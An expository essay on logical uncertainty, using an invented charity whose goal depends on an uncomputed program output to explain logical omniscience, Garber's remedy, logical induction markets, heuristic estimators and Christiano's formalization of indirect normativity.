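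The earlier confidence was not unreasonable, despite some hints against it. Researchers already knew that 3SUM is much easier in certain more powerful models of computation. Nobody knows of a similar result for satisfiability, the problem of whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Alman and Vassilevska Williams treat this difference as a sign that refuting the corresponding hypothesis about satisfiability, which still stands, might require other techniques. Before people have a proof of a logical claim, they weigh failed attempts, analogies and partial results as evidence.

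Suppose an agent's goal in September 2026 was "U1 if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, otherwise U2", and the agent gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.95. It would have built a hospital, with an expected utility of 9.5, and received 0 because the hypothesis is false. Today, someone who accepts the refutation because Lean verified the proof, without following it themselves, is in the same position as the system looking at the calculator.

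### Why standard probability theory leaves no room for this doubt

Standard probability theory does not allow a probability of 0.95 for the 3SUM hypothesis or 0.5 for F's output. The formula for the probability that U1 is correct adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which it is correct. F's output is the same in every world, so the total is 1 if F outputs 1 and 0 if F outputs 0, even before the system has seen any evidence.

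A more general derivation starts from axioms for the probabilities of sentences. Every sentence gets a number between 0 and 1, and:

- If a sentence *S* is provable, then P(*S*) = 1.
- If it is provable that *S* and *T* are not both true, then P(*S* or *T*) = P(*S*) + P(*T*).

The first axiom makes a reasoner certain of every theorem. Together, the two axioms also make it certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of. To see this, suppose that *D* provably implies *Q*. Then *D* and not-*Q* can't both be true, so

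P(*D* or not-*Q*) = P(*D*) + P(not-*Q*) = P(*D*) + 1 − P(*Q*).

No probability is greater than 1, so P(*D*) + 1 − P(*Q*) ≤ 1, which means P(*Q*) ≥ P(*D*). If the reasoner is certain of *D*, it must also be certain of *Q*. This requirement, called logical omniscience, applies no matter how long the shortest proof that *D* implies *Q* is.

Let *D* be a full description of F, its inputs and the rules of the programming language. Because F halts, someone could write down every step of its run, each following from the one before. This record would prove either that *D* implies "F outputs 1" or that *D* implies "F outputs 0". The system has read the deed and is certain of *D*, so it must assign probability 1 to one output and 0 to the other.

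According to the theory, the system picks the right building and scores 10, and it would give up none of its score to look at the calculator. But nobody can use the theory to build such a system, because the theory doesn't specify which of the two buildings the system would choose, and the designers would have to learn F's output to find out. Until somebody learns that output, a real system can't reliably score more than 6, the value of the clinics.

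Defenders of the axioms often appeal to an argument about betting. A person's degrees of belief are coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose money in every possible state of the world. Suppose that F outputs 0, and that the system pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if F outputs 1. The ticket is worthless in every possible state of the world, so it is incoherent to assign a probability of 0.5 to F outputting 1. The argument is less convincing here than for ordinary bets, because a bookmaker would need to know that F outputs 0 to exploit the system. A bookmaker who knew only what the system knows couldn't tell whether to sell it tickets or buy them from it.

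### Savage, Hacking and Garber

The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of personal probability, raised this difficulty in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

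The philosopher Hacking replied the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that the problem arises whenever something follows from what a person knows, not only with π. Hacking also found that the betting argument supports only a weaker rule, under which people should avoid bets that lose in every state that is possible as far as they know. A system that hasn't run F can assign 0.5 to each output without breaking this rule, because both are possible as far as it knows.

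Many people accepted logical omniscience as a harmless idealization. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), argued that it isn't harmless, because it also spoils the theory's account of learning from observation. In 1915, Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. If *T* is the theory and *e* is the old evidence, Bayes' rule gives

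P(*T* | *e*) = P(*e* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*e*) = 1 × P(*T*) / 1 = P(*T*),

and the evidence doesn't support the theory at all. The philosopher Clark Glymour had used this result as an objection to the whole Bayesian approach. In Garber's view, what raised Einstein's confidence was the discovery that the theory implied the oddity. That is a logical discovery, and a logically omniscient Einstein could never have made it, because he would have known about the implication from the start.

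Garber also called it absurd to treat the two kinds of ignorance so differently. Under the standard theory, people who don't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds are merely uninformed, but people who don't know the smallest prime number above a million are irrational.

One remedy he considered was to let people start out incoherent and repair their probabilities whenever they learn a logical truth. He rejected it partly because it gives too little guidance. Someone who learns that a hypothesis implies certain evidence could restore coherence by raising the probability of the hypothesis, lowering it or leaving it alone.

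His own remedy changed what counts as a possible state of the world. He gave up the ambition of a scientific robot that reasons in one language for all of science, and compared probability theory to a pocket calculator into which people enter only the sentences they need for the problem at hand. A sentence such as "hypothesis *h* implies evidence *e*" counts as a single unit with no internal structure. The possible states are then all the ways of marking the units true or false. Coherence requires certainty only about sentences that are true under every marking, such as "*h* or not-*h*".

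To make sure that "implies" still behaves somewhat like implication, Garber added one condition:

P(*A* and *B* and "*A* implies *B*") = P(*A* and "*A* implies *B*").

So a person who becomes certain of *A*, and certain that *A* implies *B*, must become certain of *B*. He proved that a probability function can meet this condition and still give a value strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence of the form "*A* implies *B*", except in the trivial case where *A* must be true and *B* must be false.

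In the charity example, the system applies Garber's method by treating "F outputs 1" as a unit, which gives two states, one in which it is true and one in which it is false. The system can assign 0.5 to each and update by Bayes' rule when it sees the calculator's display. But it could also start from 0.001 or 0.999. Coherence doesn't favour any of these numbers, so Garber's method allows uncertainty about F but doesn't determine how uncertain the system should be.

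It also doesn't remove logical omniscience completely. The system must still be certain of every sentence that is true under all markings, and such sentences can be hard to recognize when there are many units. A formula with 100 units has 2^100 possible markings, or about 10^30. Checking that a formula is true under all of them means checking that no marking makes its negation true, which is the satisfiability problem. No known algorithm for satisfiability is much faster in general than trying every marking.

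### Probabilities for all of arithmetic

Garber's pocket calculator example does not address whether any machine could assign satisfactory probabilities to every sentence of a rich language. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted such a system. Its language had to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities had to be accessible enough to serve as a design for a learning machine. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that these two requirements conflict.

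They begin with a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It has three axioms:

- Every sentence that holds however the empirical terms are interpreted has probability 1, and this includes every truth of arithmetic.
- If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability that some number has a given property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that one of the numbers up to *n* has it.

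Mercier and colleagues prove that no probability function satisfying these axioms is arithmetically definable, which means that no formula in the language of arithmetic specifies its values. This is much worse than being uncomputable, because arithmetic formulas can define every computable function and a great many uncomputable ones. The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no arithmetic formula can define truth in arithmetic. Under the axioms, the true sentences of arithmetic are exactly those with probability 1, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define truth.

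Gaifman and Snir knew about this and proposed a way around it. They counted a probability function as definable if a formula specifies its values for simple sentences about observations, such as "the fiftieth swan is white". Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic in the language. The objection matters a great deal for the charity because "F outputs 1" is a sentence of arithmetic. The proposal keeps definable probabilities for empirical matters but gives them up for logical ones.

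Mercier and colleagues then weaken the axioms by replacing truth with provability in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. This gives essentially the two axioms in the derivation above. Some probability functions that satisfy these are computable in the limit, meaning that a machine can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that converges on the right probability.

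The construction goes through a list of all sentences and adds each one to a growing theory, unless the theory already proves its negation, in which case it adds the negation. A program can never confirm that no such proof exists, but it can proceed as if there is none and revise its earlier choices if it finds one. The finished theory settles every sentence, so it gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, which evidence can't change. To get probabilities that can change, Mercier and colleagues take a weighted average of several such theories that disagree about the observations.

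They don't consider this good enough for practical use. Statisticians also rely on methods that are exactly right only in the limit, but they usually know something about how quickly the estimates improve. Here, no one can learn from any finite amount of computing how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

No probability function that satisfies even the weaker axioms is computable. If a program could calculate one, another program could go through the list of sentences, accepting or rejecting each so that its choices so far always had a joint probability above zero. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can compute such an extension. A logically omniscient reasoner about arithmetic is therefore impossible to build, however fast computers become.

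These theorems are about entire languages, but the charity needs to know only one output, which any computer with enough time and memory can find by running F. A computer can also settle any sentence of the form "this program outputs 1 within a million steps" by running the program for a million steps. The 3SUM hypothesis was harder in this respect, since nobody had a procedure that was sure to settle it. For a program that is known to halt, the obstacle is the time and memory needed to run it, as it was for Savage's digit of π.

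The system may also be wrong about how long it would take to get F's output. Running F would take years, but there could be a quicker way to get the same output, just as there turned out to be a faster way to solve 3SUM. The system can't count on one, though, because no general method predicts the outputs of all programs much faster than running them does. Computer scientists have known this since the 1960s.

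Replacing truth with provability doesn't help the system either. The record of F's run is a proof in Peano arithmetic, so even the weaker axioms require a probability of 0 or 1 for each output. A system that assigns 0.5 violates them and needs some other standard for judging whether 0.5 is sensible. Logical induction is one attempt at such a standard.

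## Assigning probabilities to an answer not yet computed

The charity's system can't compare a hospital with clinics until it has a probability for "F outputs 1". So far it has used 0.5, but Garber's method would equally have allowed 0.2 or 0.9.

A useful theory has to give a probability that a program can calculate faster than it can run F, since otherwise the system might as well run F. The probability should improve with more computation. The system's probabilities should also be consistent with known logical relations. If F is known to output either 0 or 1, the probabilities of the two outputs should add up to 1 even while the system can't prove which one F outputs.

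A theory can meet some of these demands and still be useless. Suppose a program assigns 0.5 to every sentence and switches to 1 or 0 when it finds a proof or a disproof. It eventually gets every provable sentence right. But until then it assigns 0.5 to each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π, so the probabilities add up to 5 instead of 1. Its probabilities for F's output are also the same on the day before F finishes as they were at the start.

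### Possibilities with a hidden contradiction

Hacking's weaker rule about bets lets people count a state as possible until they have ruled it out, even if it is contradictory. The charity's system considers one state in which F outputs 1 and another in which F outputs 0. One of them is contradictory, but the system can't tell which, so it divides its probability between them until its reasoning exposes the contradiction, then rules that state out.

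Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, applied a similar idea to pure arithmetic. His reasoner works with a limited set of sentences and has to respect only the implications it can establish with its resources. It can therefore treat it as possible that a particular 31-digit number is prime and also possible that it is not, although arithmetic already rules one of these out.

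This allows doubt about F, but the system still needs to know how much to have. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that relaxing the laws of probability until someone proves an implication doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before then. Their own method for assigning those probabilities uses a stock market.

### A market in unproved sentences

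In logical induction, every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner publishes prices each day and has to buy or sell shares at those prices. A price of 65 cents for "F outputs 1" means the reasoner gives that sentence a probability of 0.65.

A deductive process runs alongside the market, slowly and steadily producing proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing it as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. Their standard example is a process that by day *n* has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner tries to anticipate the process by giving high prices to sentences the process will eventually prove and low prices to those it will eventually refute.

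Traders hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so the theory needs a way to value those shares. It uses "worlds", which assign "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes everything proved so far true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. At first there are four kinds of plausible world for the charity: only "F outputs 1" is true, only "F outputs 0" is true, both are true, or neither is. Once the process has proved that F outputs exactly one of the two numbers, the last two kinds are ruled out. The first two remain until the process settles F's output. A computer can use this version of Hacking's idea because it can check any finite set of sentences for this kind of consistency.

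*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why it matters that shares are valued across plausible worlds. If a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would reflect the chance that a sentence is provable, and shares in a sentence and its negation would both be worthless if neither had a proof. Valuing shares across plausible worlds lets unprovable sentences have probabilities above zero, while the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to 1.

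A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. The program must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, so it can't run F on the first day to find out which shares to buy.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process has proved the sentence, each new share still costs 50 cents but is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader's profit then grows without limit, though it never risked more than it spent before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. More exactly, a trader exploits the market if the values of its cash plus shares, across all days and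 all worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A sequence of price lists that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Unlike the older betting argument, this criterion allows a single loss of 50 cents on a false sentence about F. It rules out only losses that an efficient program could cause repeatedly without limit.

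One reason to take the criterion seriously is that many other properties people want from a theory of logical uncertainty follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 such properties. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being unexploitable by any efficient trader, and then proved that ten others follow. Some of the remaining properties are impossible for any such algorithm. For example, a reasoner would ideally approach certainty about "every number has this property" as it checks more and more numbers, but no computable method can do this and also be logically consistent in the limit.

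### Setting the prices

The reasoner has to choose prices that no trader can exploit, but the traders' orders depend on those prices. The circularity is clearest in a sentence about its own price, such as "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it; otherwise, it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market.

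Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, extends this to any finite number of sentences at once.

The algorithm admits one more trader each day from a list of all efficient traders. It runs a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. It then merges all the copies into one large trader, in which the *k*th trader's copy with budget *b* has weight 2^(−*k*−*b*). With these weights, the merged trader's net loss can never exceed $2.

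On day *n*, the algorithm searches through possible price lists until it finds one at which the merged trader would gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world. These gains total at most $1 over all days, so the merged trader can't exploit the market. If any efficient trader could, one of its budgeted copies could too. The merged trader would then receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own profit would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

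### Five days of trading in "F outputs 1"

A small invented market shows how these pieces work together. Suppose the founders' program belongs to a series that runs the same code on larger and larger inputs. The early programs finish within minutes, while F itself would take years. Each trader has an opinion about the probability that F outputs 1, and orders

weight × (opinion − price)

shares, where a negative number means selling. Richer traders have larger weights. The price settles where the orders cancel out.

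On day 1, the only trader is A, whose opinion is always 0.5 and whose weight is 1. The price is 50 cents.

On day 2, trader B arrives, also with a weight of 1. B has noticed that eight in ten of the early programs output 1, so its opinion is 0.8. At 65 cents, B buys the 0.15 shares that A sells, so 65 cents becomes the price.

By day 3, the deductive process has settled more programs from the series. B had bought shares in those programs too, and most of them paid off, so its weight has risen to 3. The new price is (1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.725.

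On day 4, the deductive process proves that if F outputs 1, then another program, G, also outputs 1. The price of "G outputs 1" had been 60 cents. "F outputs 1" should not cost more than "G outputs 1", because G outputs 1 whenever F does. A third trader, C, sells shares in F and buys the same number in G. If F outputs 1, then so does G, and the two payments cancel. If F outputs 0, C owes nothing and may collect on G. Either way, C keeps the difference in price.

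Suppose C trades eight shares for every dollar of difference between the two prices, and the traders in G also have a total weight of 4. Then F falls to 67.5 cents and G rises to 65, with C selling 0.2 shares in F to the other traders and buying 0.2 shares in G from them. The remaining gap of 2.5 cents shrinks as C's profits let it place larger orders. The two prices already nearly satisfy the relation between them, although nobody has run either program.

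Years later, on the last day in the table, the run finishes and outputs 0. The share is now worth nothing in every plausible world, so anyone who sells it above zero is certain to profit, and the price drops to zero.

| Day | New information | Price of "F outputs 1" | System's best act | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.50 | Put clinics in schools | 6 |
| 2 | Pattern in the early programs | 0.65 | Build a hospital | 6.5 |
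| 3 | More programs fit the pattern | 0.725 | Build a hospital | 7.25 |
| 4 | F outputs 1 only if G does | 0.675 | Build a hospital | 6.75 |
| Last | F outputs 0 | 0 | Build a school | 10 |

A system that acted on day 4 would have built a hospital and received 0. B also lost money on F, but its strategy was still good, because it paid less than 80 cents for shares of a kind that had paid off eight times in ten. The real algorithm uses a growing set of traders with every kind of efficiently computable strategy, so nobody has to choose the useful ones in advance.

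### What an unexploitable market must learn

In most of their proofs about logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that the prices fail to reflect some pattern, then describe a trader that would grow rich from the failure.

The price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept swinging between below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents per swing while limiting the number of shares it held. The price approaches $1 for a theorem, $0 for a sentence that the axioms refute, and a value strictly between the two for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. In the limit, the prices satisfy all the laws of probability, including logical omniscience.

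Convergence alone is a modest achievement, because a program that assigns 0.5 to everything unproved also gets every theorem right in the end. The more impressive results concern speed. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The deductive process can prove it for a given input *n* only by running the program, which may take until a much later day. A trader can still buy shares in "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" whenever the price is low, and wait. To stop this trader from profiting without limit, the market must price the *n*th sentence close to $1 by day *n*, for every *n* from some point on, however long the runs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the others.

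The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must likewise eventually add up to about $1. If helper programs provide hints about which output is likelier, the prices can change with the hints while their total stays near $1.

Other sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can use. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of π at positions that grow extremely fast, which makes each digit easy to name but very hard to calculate. If no efficient strategy can pick out positions where 7 is more or less common than usual, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because a trader could profit by repeatedly selling shares at 15 cents.

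For a long series of programs like F, this answers the question that Garber's method left open. If half the programs output 1, and no efficient strategy can find a group of them with a different proportion, then the price must approach 50 cents. A trader could exploit a market that kept pricing them at 0.001 or 0.999 for the whole series.

### Calibration and feedback

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Logical inductors have a version of this property. If a logical inductor assigns probabilities of around 80% to infinitely many sentences in a sequence, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, then the limit is around 80%.

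The fraction of true sentences may never converge, though. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether one hard-to-calculate digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't predict the digit should assign 0.5 to each sentence. But if the fourth block is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and a reasoner that assigned 0.5 each time looks badly calibrated. The next block may make it look just as badly calibrated in the other direction. Its probabilities were sensible throughout, but its score doesn't reflect this because the 1,000 sentences share one answer and so test the reasoner only once.

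A stronger guarantee holds when the forecasts are far enough apart that an efficient program can work out how each one turned out before the next is due. The average difference between the prices and the truth then approaches zero.

Over time, a logical inductor's current price for a sentence also approaches the price it expects to give that sentence at a later date. If it expects to price "F outputs 1" at 80 cents next month, it should already price it at about 80 cents now. Skyrms used this condition to extend Good's theorem beyond outside observations, and a logical inductor comes to satisfy it approximately for changes in belief that come from further reasoning.

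### Expected values of uncomputed quantities

If the goal is either U1 or U2, the system needs only a probability that F outputs 1. A more general goal might be a program V that gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1. The system then has to work out V's expected score for a hospital without running V.

The system can write down the sentence "X is greater than 0.5" without calculating X, in the same way that anyone can write "the digit of π at position 10^30 is a 7". The market then prices it like any other sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value from such prices:

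E(X) = (1/*k*) × Σ P(X > *i*/*k*), summing over *i* = 0, 1, ..., *k* − 1.

Here *k* sets the precision and increases by one each day. With *k* = 4, suppose the market prices "X > 0" at 1, "X > 0.25" at 0.9, "X > 0.5" at 0.6 and "X > 0.75" at 0.2. The expected score is (1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.675.

The definition above always gives a value from 0 to 1. The more obvious method is to divide that range into intervals, multiply each interval's probability by its position, and add up the results. That total can exceed 1, the highest possible score, if the market's probabilities don't yet reflect the fact that V outputs only one score. For example, the market might assign 0.9 to "X is between 0.5 and 0.75" and 0.9 to "X is between 0.75 and 1". Even using the lower end of each interval, the sum is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.125.

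Over time, these expected values come to follow the usual rules. If one program's score is always the average of two other programs' scores, its expected value approaches the average of their expected values. The expected value of a quantity that is 1 if a sentence is true and 0 otherwise approaches the sentence's probability. On day 4 of the invented market, for example, a hospital is worth 10 if F outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 10 × 0.675 = 6.75. An agent can therefore rank its options by a utility function it has never evaluated, provided the function is a program it can refer to, but the quality of the ranking depends on the prices.

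### Long-run guarantees and a single decision

The theorems guarantee little about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. If the charity's system has to choose a building on day 23, the criterion doesn't protect it from relying on bad prices.

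The system also cannot calculate in general how long it should wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. With such a function, a program could decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem. It would search for a proof while checking the price, and conclude that there is none if the price was still too low after the day the function gave. But no program can decide this for all sentences of arithmetic.

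The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It tries out price lists and checks each one against every combination of truth values for the sentences being priced, and each added sentence doubles the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It also cannot focus on the sentences that matter for a decision, so it would keep pricing sentences about π even when the charity needed to know about F.

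Another difficulty is that many logical inductors exist, and their early prices depend on arbitrary details such as the order in which traders join. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, developed another model of fair bets on unproved statements, and also considered traders with limited computing power. He concluded that judging how strongly incomplete mathematical evidence supports a claim is inherently somewhat subjective. So two well-designed systems could read the same deed on the same day and build different things.

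### Answers that nobody ever checks

When the target is idealized values, the lack of checked answers is probably a more serious problem than the running time. Traders in the market gain influence by being right about sentences that the deductive process later settles. B could move the price of F because dozens of smaller programs had already finished. If F instead calculates what humanity would want after a thousand years of careful reflection, nobody has seen the output of such a procedure, and the system may have to act long before anyone does.

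The theorems still formally apply. F halts, so the deductive process eventually reaches F's output, and then the traders' shares are worth either $1 or nothing. But this might take a million years, and a trader that is badly wrong about human values could affect the prices until then.

The system could build up a record on easier versions of the question by predicting what a person would conclude after an hour's reflection, then a day's, then a month's, and checking each prediction by letting the person think. This would give it a series like the one that includes F. But the system needs to be right about the later questions in the series, and it gets feedback only on the early ones. If people tend to keep their opinions for the first year of reflection and abandon them in the tenth, a trader that had learned from the first year would have an excellent record but would still predict the ten-year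 answer incorrectly. A logical inductor would eventually correct the mistake if it received enough ten-year answers, but the charity is making its choice without any.

Logical relations between sentences somewhat constrain their probabilities even when no answer has been checked. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences where the axioms prove that at least one is true but can't prove either one separately. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, spending $5. Once the deductive process proves "one or the other", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. Traders could therefore exploit a market that kept offering those prices.

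In the same way, a system's beliefs about the outcome of reflection have to be consistent. It can't assign 0.7 to "people would choose hospitals" and 0.7 to "people would choose schools" once it knows that the procedure picks only one. But assigning them 0.9 and 0.1 is as consistent as assigning them 0.1 and 0.9. The system can therefore use consistency to rule out some sets of beliefs about F, but not to determine which of two consistent sets is closer to the truth.

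### Estimates from incomplete arguments

Mathematicians often estimate an answer from the structure of the problem instead of from a record of similar answers. For example, the prime number theorem implies that about one in ln N of the numbers around a large number N are prime, or roughly 1.4% when N is near 10^30. If N is odd, the estimated chance that it is prime doubles to 2.9%, because half of the candidates are ruled out. If 3 doesn't divide N either, the estimate rises by half to 4.3%, and if 5 doesn't, it rises by a quarter to 5.4%. None of these steps proves whether N is prime. Each one takes account of another fact and treats the facts not yet considered as unrelated.

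Further calculation can change the estimate greatly. Michael Rabin's randomized test for primes, published in 1980 and cited by Gaifman, always passes a prime and passes any other odd number at most a quarter of the time. One pass raises the probability that N is prime from 5.4% to at least 18%, and ten independent passes raise it above 99.99%, though this is not a proof.

In 2022, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed turning reasoning of this kind into a general algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity, such as the average output of a program, and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. The arguments can be much weaker than proofs. The estimator treats quantities as independent unless an argument shows a connection between them.

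Suppose F outputs 1 only if two of its subroutines both return "yes", and each seems to have an even chance of doing so. If they are independent, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If we then learn that both subroutines depend on the same intermediate result and always agree, the estimate rises to 0.5, although nobody has run either one.

This approach has an advantage over a market when nobody has checked a goal's answer, because an argument about F's code can change the estimate without any record of similar programs. But someone who wanted a hospital could present only the arguments that raise the estimate, each of which might be sound, and a market with plenty of feedback would correct for this. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed properties that a good estimator should have, but they left open the problem of finding a general algorithm with those properties. The estimator would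 also need a sensible starting point. A theorem provides one for primes, but nobody has a comparable theorem about what people would conclude after a thousand years of reflection.

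## Why values defined by idealized reflection leave logical uncertainty

Suppose the program in the charity's deed computes what the founders would choose after a thousand years of careful reflection. Let *d* be a record of the founders, such as a set of brain scans. Let F be the procedure that models their reflection, with output F(*d*) equal to 1 for hospitals and 0 for schools. Until now, F has had all its inputs built in. By treating *d* separately, we can ask how much of the system's uncertainty would remain if it knew everything about the founders.

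A lot of it may remain, and the argument for this has four premises:

1. The goal is the output of a specified procedure, F, on data *d* about people.
2. The reflection is hypothetical. Nobody carries it out, so nobody will ever observe its result.
3. Running F costs too much for the system to do it before acting.
4. The system has to act anyway.

A system can therefore know *d* completely and still have to act without knowing its goal. Its remaining uncertainty is logical, because *d* and the definition of F together determine the goal.

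Coherent extrapolated volition defines values by idealized reflection. Nobody has ever reflected for a thousand years, and the designers of an AI system can't wait a thousand years for someone to do so. Some designers also prefer hypothetical reflection to real reflection because a powerful system could interfere with real people while they deliberate.

Observation can still be useful after the system knows *d*. Suppose it finds a diary in which a founder wrote that the longer she thought about the matter, the more she favoured schools. If the scans in *d* are complete, the diary adds nothing that F would use. But the system can't calculate F(*d*), so the diary is still evidence about the result, much like the calculator's display.

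### A perfect scan of the founders

To put numbers on this, suppose the founders' record is either *d*1, with probability 0.7, or *d*2, with probability 0.3. The system has studied F without running it. It gives a probability of 0.8 that F selects U1 (hospitals) if the record is *d*1, and 0.4 if the record is *d*2. Its overall probability for U1 is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

A hospital is therefore worth 6.8, which beats the clinics at 6 and a school at 3.2.

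Suppose a perfect scan would reveal which record is true. If it is *d*1, a hospital is worth 8. If it is *d*2, a hospital is worth only 4, while a school and the clinics are worth 6 each. On average the system gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, which is only 0.6 more than without the scan, even though the scan gives it complete knowledge of the founders. A system that builds a hospital on finding *d*1 and a school on finding *d*2 will still build the wrong thing 26% of the time. The scan can even leave it less sure than before, since the likelier purpose had a probability of 0.68 at the start and has only 0.6 after *d*2.

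If the system also learns what F outputs on the true record, it gets 10. The extra 2.6 comes entirely from computation.

The system could instead run F on both possible records before anyone scans the founders. Suppose F's outputs on the two records are independent. There is a 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 chance that F selects hospitals on both and a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance that it selects schools on both. In either case, the system knows its goal without a scan and gets 10. Otherwise the goal depends on the record, and the system's best bet is the purpose F selects on *d*1, which is worth 7. The average is 0.44 × 10 + 0.56 × 7 = 8.32.

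| What the system learns before choosing | Expected utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 | 0 |
| Which record is true | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| What F outputs on each record, but not which is true | 8.32 | 1.52 |
| Both | 10 | 3.2 |

The two separate gains add up to 2.12, well short of 3.2. In this example, scanning the founders is worth more if the system already knows what F would output given the results, and running F is worth more if the system already knows which record to run it on. So how much of the loss is due to each kind of uncertainty depends on which kind the system removes first.

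### Christiano's definition

For a long time, descriptions of idealized reflection were too vague to serve as F. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a "not terrible" goal, meaning one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if pursued without any caveats. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

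The definition starts from detailed data that researchers record about a person's brain. It then specifies a brute-force search through possible mathematical models for one that explains the data. The resulting model, H, determines how the person would respond to anything they might see.

The next part, T, is the person's surroundings. H sits at a terminal connected to an idealized computer with no limits on memory or running time. This computer only has to be defined mathematically, not built. The definition could be a formal account of how the programming language Python would behave on a machine with unlimited memory.

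H can use the computer for as long as necessary and then enters a number, U, which the AI tries to maximize. In the terms used above, the brain recordings are *d*, and F consists of the search, the imaginary computer and the rule for reading off the number.

Christiano expected that a person in H's position would first create a very pleasant environment and then a community to help solve moral philosophy. Its members might be copies of the person, models of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they could take as long as they liked to work out what the AI should do.

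U is a single number, while the utility functions in earlier examples gave one number per outcome. The people in the hypothetical world can simulate the real one, including the AI, and set U according to how well they judge the AI to behave there. They could reward it for replacing itself with a better-designed agent. Whether an AI can be said to influence a number defined this way is a separate problem.

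U is the output of a fixed computation only if the process is certain to stop. If H accidentally started a calculation that never ended, the process would produce no number and U would not exist. Stopping any calculation after a million years would catch ordinary mistakes, but Christiano rejected a fixed limit for everything because the people in the hypothetical world may eventually need calculations longer than any limit chosen in advance. One reader suggested giving the imaginary computer the power to determine whether any given program will stop. No real program can do this, so F would no longer be a program that anyone could run, even in principle.

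Even if it does stop, no physical computer could complete the search, let alone the reflection that comes after it. There are about 10^301 different strings of 1,000 bits, and a useful model of a brain would be much longer than that. In that case U has a definite value, just as a digit of π does, but nobody will ever calculate it.

### Beliefs about U without running it

Christiano argued that an AI could act on this goal even though it couldn't work out U exactly, because it could have well-founded beliefs about U and which actions are good according to U. For example, it could conclude that torturing people is probably bad according to U, because the people who define U would almost certainly object to it.

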